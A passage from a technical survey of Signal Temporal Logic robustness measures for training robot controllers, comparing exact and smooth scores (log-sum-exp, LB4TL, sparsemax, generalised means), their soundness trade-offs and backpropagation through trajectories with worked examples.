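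Varnai and Dimarogonas propose that a score for "and" should have the shadow-lifting property: when all parts are equal and non-zero, raising any one of them should raise the total. The plain minimum lacks this property, but several smooth replacements have it. It is less clear how much the property helps in practice. In *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021), Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues tuned nine parameters of a simulated robot arm that had to visit three regions in three time windows. With Bayesian optimisation, 12.7% of the trials satisfied every requirement under the standard score, compared with 27.4% under the score that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed. But the best result, 29.9%, came from a smooth score that Dhonthi and colleagues list as lacking shadow-lifting, and the worst, 9.9%, came from one that has it. The study ran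 few trials, each taking about 25 minutes, and it is stronger evidence for trying alternatives to the plain minimum than for attributing the minimum's weakness to its lack of shadow-lifting.

Whatever score the training uses, recording the result for each part of the formula separately takes almost no extra effort. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues describe a pancake-flipping controller that completed its task in only 4 of 23 runs. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, and most failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards.

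### Units act as weights

A minimum compares numbers regardless of what they measure, so changing units can change which part of a formula is critical. Suppose a robot must stop within 0.5 metres of a dock and within 0.2 radians of straight ahead, and it stops 0.8 metres away at an angle of 0.4 radians. The distance part scores −0.3 and the angle part −0.2, so distance is critical. If the engineer writes the angle in degrees, the angle part scores about −11.5 and becomes critical instead. The robot's behaviour is the same in both cases. The truth of the formula is also the same, because multiplying a predicate by a positive number never changes its sign.

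Robustness can compare quantities on very different scales. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment the score is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. The engine term runs into the thousands and the speed term into the tens, so one can completely mask the other. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would turn 4,000 into 240,000 and make the masking worse.

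Kress-Gazit and colleagues show the effect on a real robot arm that pushes a bowl. The specification requires the arm's height to be above 0.25 whenever a contact sensor reads above 100. Without contact the sensor reads about 20, so runs in which the arm never touches the bowl score about 80, in sensor units. Runs with contact score close to 0, in units of height, and some are slightly negative. Because the two scores are in different units, the gap between them doesn't show which runs were safer.

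Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that a score which mixes units has no direct physical meaning, and they suggest dividing each signal by its known operating range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a car that must either keep its speed below 50 for 10 seconds or exceed 2,700 rpm within 30 seconds. In one run the speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1,000 rpm, so the two halves score 45 and −1,700, and the whole requirement scores 45. That is close to 50, the most the speed half can score, but it looks like a narrow margin next to values in the thousands. The paper proposes scaling the score by the range of the part that produced it.

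Rescaling part of a formula also changes how much that part influences the score, as a penalty weight does in a reward. If someone writes the limit for the point on the line as 10(3 − x) ≥ 0, the same trajectories satisfy the requirement, but the controller's best weight moves from about 0.45 to about 0.69. The point then finishes 0.09 from the limit instead of 0.5. An engineer who trains on robustness therefore still has to tune these scales, but a poor choice cannot make a violating trajectory score above a satisfying one, as a poor penalty weight can.

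### Depth, duration and delay

Since "always" takes a minimum over time, the score depends only on the worst moment, not on how long the violation lasts. With θ = 1.1, the point passes the limit by 0.3 at step 1 and by 0.003 at step 3, so the score is −0.3. A point that jumped to 3.3 and stayed there would also score −0.3. A trajectory that spent an hour 0.1 past the limit would score higher, at −0.1.

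This measure is reasonable for a wall, where the depth of the collision is what counts, but poor for something like overheating. The formula can express the difference. For example, G[0,3] (x > 3 → F[0,2] x ≤ 3) allows the point to pass the limit as long as it returns within two steps.

"Eventually" has the same limitation. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must rise above zero within a window. One stays positive for much of the window, one spikes briefly, and one rises just before the deadline. All three reach the same height and get the same score, but a slight delay would make the last one fail. Donzé and Maler therefore also define time robustness, which measures tolerance to delay. For each predicate at each step, it counts how long the predicate has already had its current truth value, positive for true and negative for false, and combines the counts using the same minima and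 maxima. With θ = 0.4 the point reaches position 2 exactly at the deadline, so the goal part has a count of 0. With θ = 0.5 it arrives one step early and has a count of 1, although the ordinary scores, 0.352 and 0.375, are almost equal. Time robustness jumps whenever a predicate changes truth value, which makes it awkward for gradient methods. Some work combines the two measures, most recently *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

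### Scores over many trajectories

A controller has to work from many starting states, and it is tempting to summarise its scores by their mean. Here are the scores of two weights for the point on the line from five starting positions:

| Start | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.080 | 0.320 |
| −1 | 0.136 | 0.256 |
| 0 | 0.352 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 0.064 |
| Mean | 0.211 | 0.192 |
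| Satisfaction rate | 80% | 100% |

The mean favours θ = 0.4, which misses the deadline when starting from −2. Large margins elsewhere offset the failure, a trade that a requirement should rule out. Mixed units make this worse. For example, if nine runs of the bowl-pushing arm score 80 and one scores −0.05, the mean is about 72. Hashemi and colleagues avoid the problem by training the controller to maximise the lowest score among the sampled starting states, which would favour θ = 0.6 here.

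An evaluation should report the satisfaction rate alongside any average score. The rate depends on where the runs start and what conditions they run under. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four initial arrangements of the shirt. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it succeeded in none of 8 runs from the same four arrangements.

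## Smooth versions of robustness and what each gives up

The gradient of exact robustness depends on one predicate at one step, and it can reverse abruptly when another predicate becomes critical. This makes gradient-based training harder, so researchers replace the minima and maxima with smooth functions. Every replacement loses some property of exact robustness, and with some of them a positive score no longer guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula.

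### What minima and maxima do to a gradient

For the point on the line, the slope of the score jumps from about 2.7 to −2.7 at the peak near θ = 0.45. If a program starts at θ = 0.4 and repeatedly adds 0.02 times the slope, the weight moves to 0.465, 0.413, 0.475 and 0.426. It keeps jumping over the peak because the slope does not shrink as the weight gets close.

Predicates that are not critical have a slope of zero, so in the drone mission with 7,200 steps, the whole gradient would come from a single state. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, call this locality when other time steps have no effect on the score, and masking when other subformulas have no effect. They maximised five scores joined by "and", then five joined by "or", using a smooth approximation sharp enough to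 behave much like the exact functions. With "and", the lowest score rose until another became the lowest, so all five eventually became positive, but only after many iterations. With "or", only the score that started highest rose. An optimiser then never tries the other options, even if the system cannot reach the one it started nearest to.

For linear dynamics and linear predicates, a mixed-integer program can maximise robustness exactly. But it needs an integer variable for every predicate at every step, and Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) note in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* that the running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019), a 15-step task with two regions and one obstacle needed 70 integer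 variables. The program also returns a list of actions for one starting state rather than a controller.

### Log-sum-exp

Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, credit Pant, Abbas and Mangharam with pioneering smooth robustness in 2017. Their formulas for m scores z₁, …, zₘ are

max ≈ (1/β) ln( e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βzₘ) )

min ≈ −(1/β) ln( e^(−βz₁) + … + e^(−βzₘ) )

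The parameter β > 0 sets the sharpness of the smooth maximum. The partial derivative of the smooth maximum with respect to each score zᵢ is e^(βzᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βzⱼ). These derivatives act as weights that are all positive and add up to 1, with the largest score getting the most weight.

Using this minimum with β = 10 for the "and" in the requirement for the point on the line rounds off the peak. The same gradient steps from θ = 0.4 now give 0.458, 0.446, 0.451 and 0.449, so the weight settles. With β = 20 the peak is sharper, and steps of this size jump back and forth across it again. A large β keeps the score close to exact robustness but also brings back the abrupt change in slope.

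The smooth minimum lies at or below the true minimum, which is harmless if one wants to avoid false claims of satisfaction. The smooth maximum lies at or above the true maximum, by up to ln(m)/β. The error is largest when all m scores are equal. Take "eventually" over 50 steps, and suppose the predicate is −0.1 at every one of them. The trajectory violates the formula, and its robustness is −0.1. With β = 10, log-sum-exp gives

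−0.1 + ln(50)/10 ≈ +0.29

A coarse version of this score can also have the wrong sign for the point on the line. With θ = 0.3, the point narrowly misses its goal, but the smooth score is about +0.06 when β = 2 throughout the formula.

*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows that "until" routinely produces ties like these fifty equal scores. Suppose a robot arm must stay out of a zone until it picks up a part, which it must do within a certain window. The score of "until" is a maximum over the possible pick-up steps, and the score of each step includes the minimum clearance from the zone up to that step. If the arm enters the zone before the window opens, every pick-up step has the same negative minimum. In the paper's simulation, 51 steps tied this way, and a trajectory with robustness −0.05 scored +0.023.

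The approximation error can let an optimiser return a trajectory that violates the specification. Damera and colleagues also minimised the effort of a simulated wheeled robot that had to stay out of a red disk until it reached a green one, constraining the log-sum-exp score to be at least zero. The optimiser returned a trajectory that met the constraint but cut 0.058 metres into the red disk.

One remedy is to require a score above the largest possible error. Another is to subtract ln(m)/β from each smooth maximum, which makes the measure sound. Damera and colleagues call this version the sound log-sum-exp. Raising β also works, but the required value depends on the trajectory. The 50-step example needs β above 39, and a violation one-tenth as deep needs β above 390.

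### A maximum that never overshoots

Gilpin and colleagues keep the log-sum-exp minimum and replace the maximum with a weighted average:

max ≈ ( z₁e^(kz₁) + … + zₘe^(kzₘ) ) / ( e^(kz₁) + … + e^(kzₘ) )

Since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, this formula never overshoots. Fifty scores of −0.1 average to −0.1.

The smooth score of a formula is at or below its robustness, so a positive smooth score proves satisfaction. The proof of this soundness property works outwards from the predicates, whose scores are exact. If the smooth scores of some subformulas are at or below their exact scores, then the true maximum of the smooth scores is at or below the true maximum of the exact scores, and the smooth maximum is no higher than the true maximum it approximates. The same argument works for minima. Negation would turn a lower bound into an upper bound, so the formula must have "not"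 only in front of predicates. Any STL formula can be rewritten in that form.

The drawback of the weighted average is that it gives some satisfying trajectories negative scores. If the condition inside "eventually" has a value of 0.1 at one step and −0.1 at the other 49, the weighted average is −0.074 with k = 10 and almost exactly 0.1 with k = 50.

The smooth maximum, being a weighted average, can also fall when one of its values rises. This follows from the derivative that Gilpin and colleagues give. With k = 10 and two steps whose values are 0 and −0.5, the smooth maximum is −0.003. Raising the second value to −0.2 lowers the smooth maximum to −0.024, because the second value now has more weight in the average. Part of the gradient therefore pushes low values further down. For "eventually" this may do little harm, since only one step has to succeed, but the gradient doesn't steer the optimiser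 towards a second way of satisfying the specification.

Welikala and colleagues compare all four ways of using log-sum-exp and weighted averages to approximate the minimum and maximum. Using a weighted average for the minimum and log-sum-exp for the maximum gives an upper bound on robustness. A negative score then proves violation, which is what falsification needs. If both use the same approximation, the score proves neither satisfaction nor violation. They also add up the possible errors through a formula, so an engineer can calculate a measure's accuracy before choosing β and k.

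LB4TL, the smooth score that Hashemi and colleagues designed for training neural controllers, starts from an exact way to write the maximum and minimum of two numbers. With ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), a function common in neural networks,

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

LB4TL replaces ReLU with smooth functions. In the maximum it uses swish, z/(1 + e^(−βz)), which never exceeds ReLU, and in the minimum it uses softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which is never below ReLU. Both changes lower the result, so LB4TL is sound.

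For two inputs, these formulas are algebraically equivalent to those of Gilpin and colleagues. For more inputs, LB4TL combines them pairwise in a tree. This changes the maximum, but the minimum stays the same because log-sum-exp gives the same result in any grouping. The main benefit is speed. The tree's depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, and Hashemi and colleagues found that training on a complex formula was several times faster with LB4TL than with earlier smooth measures. On simple formulas, the measures performed about equally well.

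### Averages that keep the right sign

Mehdipour and colleagues wanted a score that takes every subformula and every time step into account. They scale all signals to the range −1 to 1 and define "and" with two different means:

- If every score is positive, the result is ((1 + z₁)(1 + z₂)…(1 + zₘ))^(1/m) − 1, a geometric mean shifted by 1.
- If any score is zero or negative, the result is the arithmetic mean of the scores after positive scores have become 0.

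For "or", the program negates the scores, applies "and" and negates the result. "Always" applies "and" across time steps, and "eventually" applies "or". The result always has the same sign as exact robustness, so a positive score proves satisfaction and a negative one proves violation.

Scores of 0.2 and 0.2 combine to 0.2, while 0.2 and 1 combine to 0.55. The exact minimum is 0.2 in both cases. The new score is higher for the second trajectory because one of its two parts scores higher, but it no longer measures a safe margin, because 0.55 is well above the weaker score.

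Under this measure, a trajectory scores higher on "eventually" if it satisfies the predicate at many steps. Mehdipour and colleagues tested whether this helps against disturbances. They optimised open-loop actions for a simulated robot that had to visit two regions in two time windows, once with log-sum-exp and once with their own score, then added random noise to the actions. The log-sum-exp plan kept the robot in each region for one step and failed in 58% of simulations. The plan from their score kept it in one region for two steps and the other for three, and failed in 41%.

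However, the improvement comes from changing the task. Varnai and Dimarogonas object that the averaged score rewards reaching the goals sooner and staying longer, which the engineer may not want. For example, a delivery robot that must eventually visit a doorway should probably not stay there.

The switch between the two means is also abrupt. If one part of an "and" scores 0.8 and the other falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the combined score drops from 0.35 to −0.005. This jump lies on the boundary between satisfaction and violation, which any controller that starts out violating its formula has to cross to satisfy it.

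### Three properties that cannot coexist

A better choice of means cannot remove this problem entirely. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no "and" operator A has all of the following properties:

- It is sound in both directions: A(ρ₁, ρ₂) is at least zero when both scores are, and negative when either score is.
- It is idempotent: A(ρ, ρ) = ρ, so requiring the same thing twice does not change the score.
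- It is smooth, with slopes that exist and change continuously everywhere.

The proof holds one of the scores, ρ₂, at a positive value and lets the other, ρ₁, rise through zero. By soundness, A changes from negative to non-negative as ρ₁ passes zero, and A is continuous, so A(0, ρ₂) = 0. This is true for every positive ρ₂, so A stays at zero along the positive ρ₂ axis, and its slope with respect to ρ₂ at the origin is zero. By the same argument, so is its slope with respect to ρ₁.

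If a smooth function A has both slopes zero at the origin, then A(ε, ε) must be much smaller than ε for tiny ε. This contradicts idempotence, which requires A(ε, ε) = ε.

The existing measures escape in different ways. The weighted-average minimum is smooth and idempotent but unsound. The arithmetic-geometric score is sound in both directions and idempotent but not smooth. Uzun and colleagues keep two-way soundness and smoothness and drop idempotence. The version of their formula in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) and *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines the "and" of n scores as

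( cⁿ + p₁²p₂²…pₙ² )^(1/(2n)) − ( c + (q₁² + … + qₙ²)/n )^(1/2)

Here pᵢ is the larger of ρᵢ and 0, qᵢ is the smaller of ρᵢ and 0, and c is a small positive constant. If every score is positive, the first term exceeds √c and the second equals it, so the result is positive. If any score is negative, the product is zero, so the first term equals √c, the second exceeds it, and the result is negative. The squares remove the kinks that pᵢ and qᵢ have at zero.

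Only the sign of this construction's output is exact, although both 2026 papers call the construction itself exact. With c = 0.01, for example, two scores of 0.1 combine to about 0.019 rather than 0.1. The gradient also shrinks to zero on the boundary between satisfaction and violation, so a trajectory that only just fails gets a weak gradient towards satisfaction. A smaller c narrows this flat region but makes the slope change more abruptly within it.

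Damera and colleagues describe a generalised-mean measure from Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta. If all scores are positive, it takes the power mean ((z₁ᵖ + … + zₘᵖ)/m)^(1/p), or the geometric mean when p = 0. Otherwise it takes the negative of a power mean of order q over the absolute values of the negative scores. As p falls and q rises, the result moves from an average towards the exact minimum, so the engineer can choose how much the non-critical steps count. The measure keeps the right sign, but it still switches formula where the lowest score crosses zero.

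Lower bounds such as those of Gilpin and colleagues need only one-way soundness, but even that is incompatible with being both smooth and idempotent. Suppose A is smooth and idempotent, with slopes g₁ and g₂ at the origin. Idempotence makes g₁ + g₂ = 1. One-way soundness forbids a positive result when ρ₁ is slightly negative, however large ρ₂ is, so g₂ cannot be positive. By the same argument, g₁ cannot be positive, so the two cannot add up to 1.

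A smooth and sound measure therefore cannot be idempotent, and the lower bounds fail idempotence by scoring ties too low. Two equal scores ρ combine to ρ − ln(2)/β under the log-sum-exp minimum, and to ρ − γ/4 under the sparsemax minimum of Damera and colleagues, where γ is a smoothing parameter. If ρ lies between 0 and γ/4, the trajectory satisfies both parts but the sparsemax score is negative. This breaks two-way soundness as well, but a positive score still guarantees satisfaction.

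### Shadow-lifting and a mixed result

Shadow-lifting requires that when all M parts of an "and" have the same non-zero score, the slope of the total with respect to each part is positive. Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that each slope equals 1/M if the operator is idempotent, treats all parts alike, and is smooth at such a point.

Under this definition, log-sum-exp also has the shadow-lifting property, since its M weights are equal at a tie. In the robot-arm study by Dhonthi and colleagues, the measure of Gilpin and colleagues did best among the smooth scores with Bayesian optimisation, and plain log-sum-exp succeeded only a third as often. Both use the same smooth minimum, so shadow-lifting in "and" cannot explain the difference.

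Varnai and Dimarogonas propose an operator that uses each score's relative distance from the lowest score, rᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρ_min)/ρ_min. If the lowest score is positive, the operator averages the scores with weights e^(−νrᵢ), where ν sets the sharpness. If the lowest score is negative, it averages the values ρ_min·e^(rᵢ) with weights e^(νrᵢ). The operator is two-way sound, idempotent and shadow-lifting, and its slopes are continuous except where several parts tie for the lowest score.

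It also sometimes lowers the combined score when an individual score improves. With ν = 3, scores of −1 and −0.5 combine to −0.93, but raising the −0.5 to 0 lowers the result to −0.97. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that this is unavoidable for any operator with all the properties they require, which also include that scaling all the scores scales the result by the same factor.

Their case study is a simulated robot that must keep visiting two nearby circles, reaching each at least once in every four-second window. The learning algorithm tries random variations of the controller's parameters and moves towards the better ones, so it uses no gradients. In some configurations a hand-designed feedback rule guided the search. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found a feasible solution:

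| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the new score succeeded, it reached satisfaction 20–25% sooner than exact robustness, but without guidance exact robustness succeeded more often, in 21 runs compared with 15. The arithmetic-geometric score did worst throughout, and Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that its jumps disrupt the learning algorithm. One small task isn't enough to determine which score is best, but the results show that a score with better mathematical properties can lead a search to the wrong solution more often.

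### How a long wait dilutes the gradient

Spreading the gradient over many steps creates a new problem when few of the steps matter. For example, an arm with the specification "always stay out of the zone" might dip into the zone briefly and then wait just outside it. Only the steps inside the zone need to change, but the waiting steps have almost the same score and there may be thousands of them, so together they can receive most of the gradient.

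Suppose k steps share the lowest score and N others lie a gap Δ above it. Under the log-sum-exp minimum, the share of the gradient on the k violating steps is

k / (k + N e^(−βΔ))

With k = 10, Δ = 0.1 and β = 10, the share is 21% for 100 waiting steps and 0.3% for 10,000. The remaining gradient pushes the waiting steps further from the zone, where they already satisfy the requirement. (This differs from the vanishing of gradients as they pass back through the dynamics, which can happen with any score.)

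Damera and colleagues avoid the dilution by giving distant scores a weight of exactly zero. Their smooth maximum starts from

M(z) = the largest value of p₁z₁ + … + pₘzₘ − (γ/2)(p₁² + … + pₘ²)

over all weights p₁, …, pₘ that are at least zero and add up to 1. Without the second term, the best choice would put all the weight on the largest score. The second term penalises concentration, so scores close to the largest also get some weight. The solution, known as sparsemax, is pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)/γ, with the threshold τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Any score below τ gets nothing.

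Adding γ/(2m) to M(z) gives a smooth maximum that is never above the true one. The smooth minimum is −M(−z) − γ/2. For scores of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.9 with γ = 0.2, the smooth minimum puts weights of 0.625 and 0.375 on the first two scores and zero on the third. Its value is about 0.072, while the true minimum is 0.1.

Each operator's smooth value is at most γ/2 below the exact value, regardless of the number of scores m it combines, whereas the error bound of log-sum-exp grows with ln(m). The errors add up along the nested operators of a formula, so an engineer can calculate the largest possible total error before running any simulation. A smooth score of at least 0.2 also guarantees a robustness of at least 0.2, a margin that scores preserving only the sign do not guarantee.

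The k violating steps receive at least a min(1, kΔ/γ) share of the gradient, a bound that does not depend on N. In the example above, γ = 0.9 allows about the same error as log-sum-exp does over 110 steps, and the violating steps receive the whole gradient whether there are 100 or 10,000 waiting steps.

The main test used a simulated seven-joint arm beside a person. The arm's hand overshot into the person's zone by 1 centimetre for about 0.3 seconds and then waited outside until it was time to pick up a part. Damera and colleagues lengthened the task from 10 to 80 seconds, set the measures to the same worst-case error where that was possible, and recorded the share of the gradient on the steps inside the zone:

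| Measure | 10-second task | 80-second task |
|---|---|---|
| Sound log-sum-exp | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Generalised mean, p = 0, q = 1 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| Generalised mean, p = −10, q = 10 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Sparsemax | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They then optimised the arm's torques at 16 pairs of pick-up and handover locations, starting from trajectories that violated the formula. With sparsemax, the typical run first satisfied the formula after one or two updates, whether the task lasted 10, 20 or 40 seconds. With the sound log-sum-exp, it took between 4.5 and 19.5 updates, with longer tasks needing more. The sharper generalised mean was as fast as sparsemax, but after 100 updates on the 40-second task its trajectories had a median robustness of about 0.01, compared with 0.17 for sparsemax.

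This was trajectory optimisation, not controller training, so it adjusted a separate list of torques for each starting point. A neural controller uses the same weights to produce the action at every step, so a change that moves the arm out of the zone also affects how it waits. The bound on the gradient's share still applies to the score, but the gain in speed may not carry over.

Sparsemax also has drawbacks. Because it gives ties a low score, it rejected trajectories with robustness below about 0.17 in the arm task, compared with 0.13 for the sound log-sum-exp. Three of 32 sparsemax runs on the 40-second task never met their own constraint. A step with zero weight also has no effect on the loss, even just before it becomes critical.

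### Choosing a measure

Soundness matters most when an optimiser treats the smooth score as a constraint and accepts the first trajectory that meets it. In training, soundness matters less and gradient quality matters more, because a program can differentiate the smooth score and still use exact robustness, which takes little computation, to decide when to stop. Some programs start with a low sharpness, so that many steps contribute, and raise it later. Uzun and colleagues warn that changing the sharpness this way adds variables and can undo an optimiser's convergence guarantees.

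In *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks*, Matheu, Damera and colleagues (2026) smooth the formula's truth value instead of its robustness score. They treat each predicate as a random variable that is true, false or unknown, and calculate the probability that the whole formula is true. This suits a planner that looks only part of the way through a task, because an unfinished task counts as unknown rather than failed. However, the probability does not measure the margin by which the formula is satisfied or violated.

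In the table, "smooth" means that the slopes exist and are continuous everywhere, and "idempotent" refers to the "and" operator.

| Measure | Positive score proves satisfaction | Negative score proves violation | Smooth | Idempotent | Never above exact robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Log-sum-exp | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Log-sum-exp minimum, weighted-average maximum | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
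| LB4TL | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | yes | except at ties | yes | no |
| Smooth generalised mean (Uzun and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sparsemax | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

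## Training a controller by differentiating through its own trajectories

Smooth robustness has a gradient with respect to every state on a trajectory, but training can change only the controller's weights. Each state depends on those weights through all the earlier actions, so training has to backpropagate the gradient through the whole trajectory.

### The training loop

Hashemi and colleagues treat one use of the controller followed by one step of the dynamics as a unit. They chain together K copies of this unit, where K is the number of steps in the formula's horizon, and every copy shares the same weights. In each training iteration, the program simulates K steps from each of a batch of starting states and stores every state and action. It then computes the smooth score and backpropagates through the formula, the dynamics and the controller to find the derivative for each weight. After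 each update it checks the exact robustness, and it stops once every sampled starting state scores above zero or above a chosen margin.

The backward pass needs the derivatives of the dynamics, so this method requires known equations of motion or a simulator that supplies derivatives.

### The chain rule

A state sₖ affects the score in two ways. The formula may contain a predicate that depends on sₖ directly, and sₖ also influences every later state. Let λₖ be the derivative of the score with respect to sₖ when both effects count. At the last step there are no later states, so

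λ_K = ∂ρ/∂s_K

and for earlier steps

λₖ = ∂ρ/∂sₖ + λₖ₊₁ (∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂s)

The bracket describes how a small change in sₖ alters the next state. The change carries over through the dynamics (∂f/∂s), and it also makes the controller choose a different action, which the dynamics then act on (∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂s). The gradient for the weights adds up their effect on the action at each step:

dρ/dθ = the sum over k from 0 to K − 1 of λₖ₊₁ · ∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂θ

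The derivatives of f and π in both formulas are evaluated at step k. Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, computes every λₖ and the whole sum in one backward pass, however many weights the network has. Each step multiplies in another bracketed factor, so over a long horizon the products can shrink towards zero or grow very large.

### One update by hand

For the point on the line, f(x, u) = x + u and π(x) = θ(3 − x). Both ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂u are 1, ∂π/∂x is −θ, and ∂π/∂θ is 3 − x, so the bracket is 1 − θ. At θ = 0.2, the bracket is 0.8 and, with exact robustness, the critical predicate is x ≥ 2 at step 3, so λ₃ = 1. The backward pass then gives λ₂ = 0.8 and λ₁ = 0.64.

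| Step k | Gap 3 − xₖ | λₖ₊₁ | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1 | 1.92 |

The total is 5.76, which matches the closed formula. While the goal part is critical, the score is 1 − 3(1 − θ)³, so its slope is 9(1 − θ)², which is 5.76 at θ = 0.2.

An extra push of 1 at step 0 moves the final position by only 0.64, because the remaining gap is smaller and the controller then takes smaller steps. If a programmer forgot this feedback and treated each λ as 1, the gradient would be 7.32. Raising θ slightly is enough to detect the mistake. When θ goes from 0.2 to 0.21, the score rises by 0.057, from −0.536 to −0.479, which is close to the 0.0576 that the correct gradient predicts.

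With a step size of 0.02, the first update adds 0.115 to the weight:

| Updates so far | θ | Exact score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.536 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.037 | 4.22 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.351 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.464 | 0.461 | −2.58 |

If training stops at the first positive score, it ends after one update, and the point finishes at 2.037. Any error that shortens the run by 0.04 would then make it miss the goal. Requiring a margin of 0.3 takes one more update. The third update moves the weight past the peak at θ ≈ 0.45, and without smoothing the weight then keeps jumping back and forth across it.

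### From a formula to a computation graph

Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX compute these derivatives automatically. They record each calculation as a computation graph, whose nodes are simple operations, and apply the chain rule along its edges. A neural network is already such a graph. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) showed how to build one for any STL formula, with a PyTorch tool called STLCG.

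STLCG first splits the formula into a tree. For the point's requirement, the root is "and", its two branches are F[0,3] and G[0,3], and the leaves are the predicates x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 3. STLCG then calculates scores from the leaves up to the root. Each node passes up a list of scores, one for every step, because an operator further up may use the subformula's score at any step in its window.

For "eventually" and "always", STLCG reads the list backwards in time and keeps the recent values in a short memory. In an example from Leung and colleagues, it evaluates F[0,2] (s > 0) on the signal 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1. Starting from the end, it takes the maximum of each value and the two after it, repeating the last value where the signal runs out, which gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 1 in normal order. This takes one pass, so the computation time grows in proportion to the signal's length. For "until", it can grow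 with the square of the length. Leung and colleagues prove that the graph reproduces the exact robustness of every formula when it uses true minima and maxima.

Their planning examples use the gradient differently from the loop above. In one, a simulated robot crossing a plane must stay in certain boxes for five time steps each and avoid a circle. The optimiser adjusts all states and actions at once, and a penalty discourages violations of the dynamics. Unrolling a controller makes every trajectory obey the training dynamics from the first update, but every state then depends on the same controller's weights.

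Padding in such libraries can change the result without any warning. If a simulation stops before the formula's horizon, the library fills the missing steps with some value, and the score may depend on that value. Repeating the last state, for example, amounts to assuming that the robot stays where it is. Simulating up to the horizon makes padding unnecessary.

The other difference is the definition of "φ₁ until φ₂". STLCG requires φ₁ to still hold at the step where φ₂ becomes true, whereas Hashemi and colleagues require it only before that step. For "x ≤ 2 until x ≥ 2" within three steps, with θ = 0.4 and positions 0, 1.2, 1.92 and 2.352, the score is +0.08 under Hashemi and colleagues' definition and −0.08 under STLCG's. No trajectory can score above zero under STLCG's definition, because x would have to be below 2 and above 2 at the same step, so a controller trained with it could not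 meet this requirement with any margin.

### Computing every step at once

Reading a signal one step at a time makes poor use of a graphics processor (GPU), which is fast because it does many calculations in parallel. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) replaced the backward pass with masking, a technique from the transformer networks behind language models.

To compute F[1,3], the program builds a square table with one column for each step at which it needs a score, and copies the whole signal into every column. In column t, it overwrites every entry outside steps t + 1 to t + 3 with a huge negative number. It then takes the maximum of each column, processing all the columns at once. For the signal 0, 1, 2, …, 7, the first column keeps 1, 2 and 3 and yields 3, the next yields 4, and so on. "Always" works the same way, with minima and huge positive numbers.

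Kapoor and colleagues timed both methods on six formulas, using batches of eight signals of up to 512 steps. The table gives the median change in computing time when masking replaces the step-by-step method.

| Formula | JAX, GPU | PyTorch, GPU | JAX, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −93% | −86% | −38% |
| Eventually always | −97% | −89% | −52% |
| Until | −91% | −94% | +822% |
| Four regions in order | −96% | −78% | −68% |
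| One region, then stay in another | −95% | −81% | −69% |
| Ten regions in any order | −98% | −84% | −73% |

A 95% cut makes the calculation 20 times as fast. On the GPU, the masking time hardly grew with the signal's length, except for "until". But masking takes more memory, because the square table has about T² entries for T steps, and "until" needs a cube with about T³. At 512 steps the cube has 134 million entries per trajectory, and for the drone mission with 7,200 steps it would have more than 370 billion.

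These figures cover only scoring the trajectory against the formula. The program still has to simulate the trajectory one step at a time, because the controller needs state k + 1 to choose action k + 1. The speedup for a whole training run therefore depends on how much of its time went into scoring.

Masking also removes an error in some smooth scores. The weighted-average maximum gives a different answer when applied to two numbers at a time than when applied to all of them at once. With sharpness k = 1, the smooth maximum of 1, 0 and 0 is 0.58, but combining them in pairs gives 0.49 if the 1 comes first and 0.73 if it comes last, so the score would depend on when the peak occurs. Masking avoids this by processing the whole window together.

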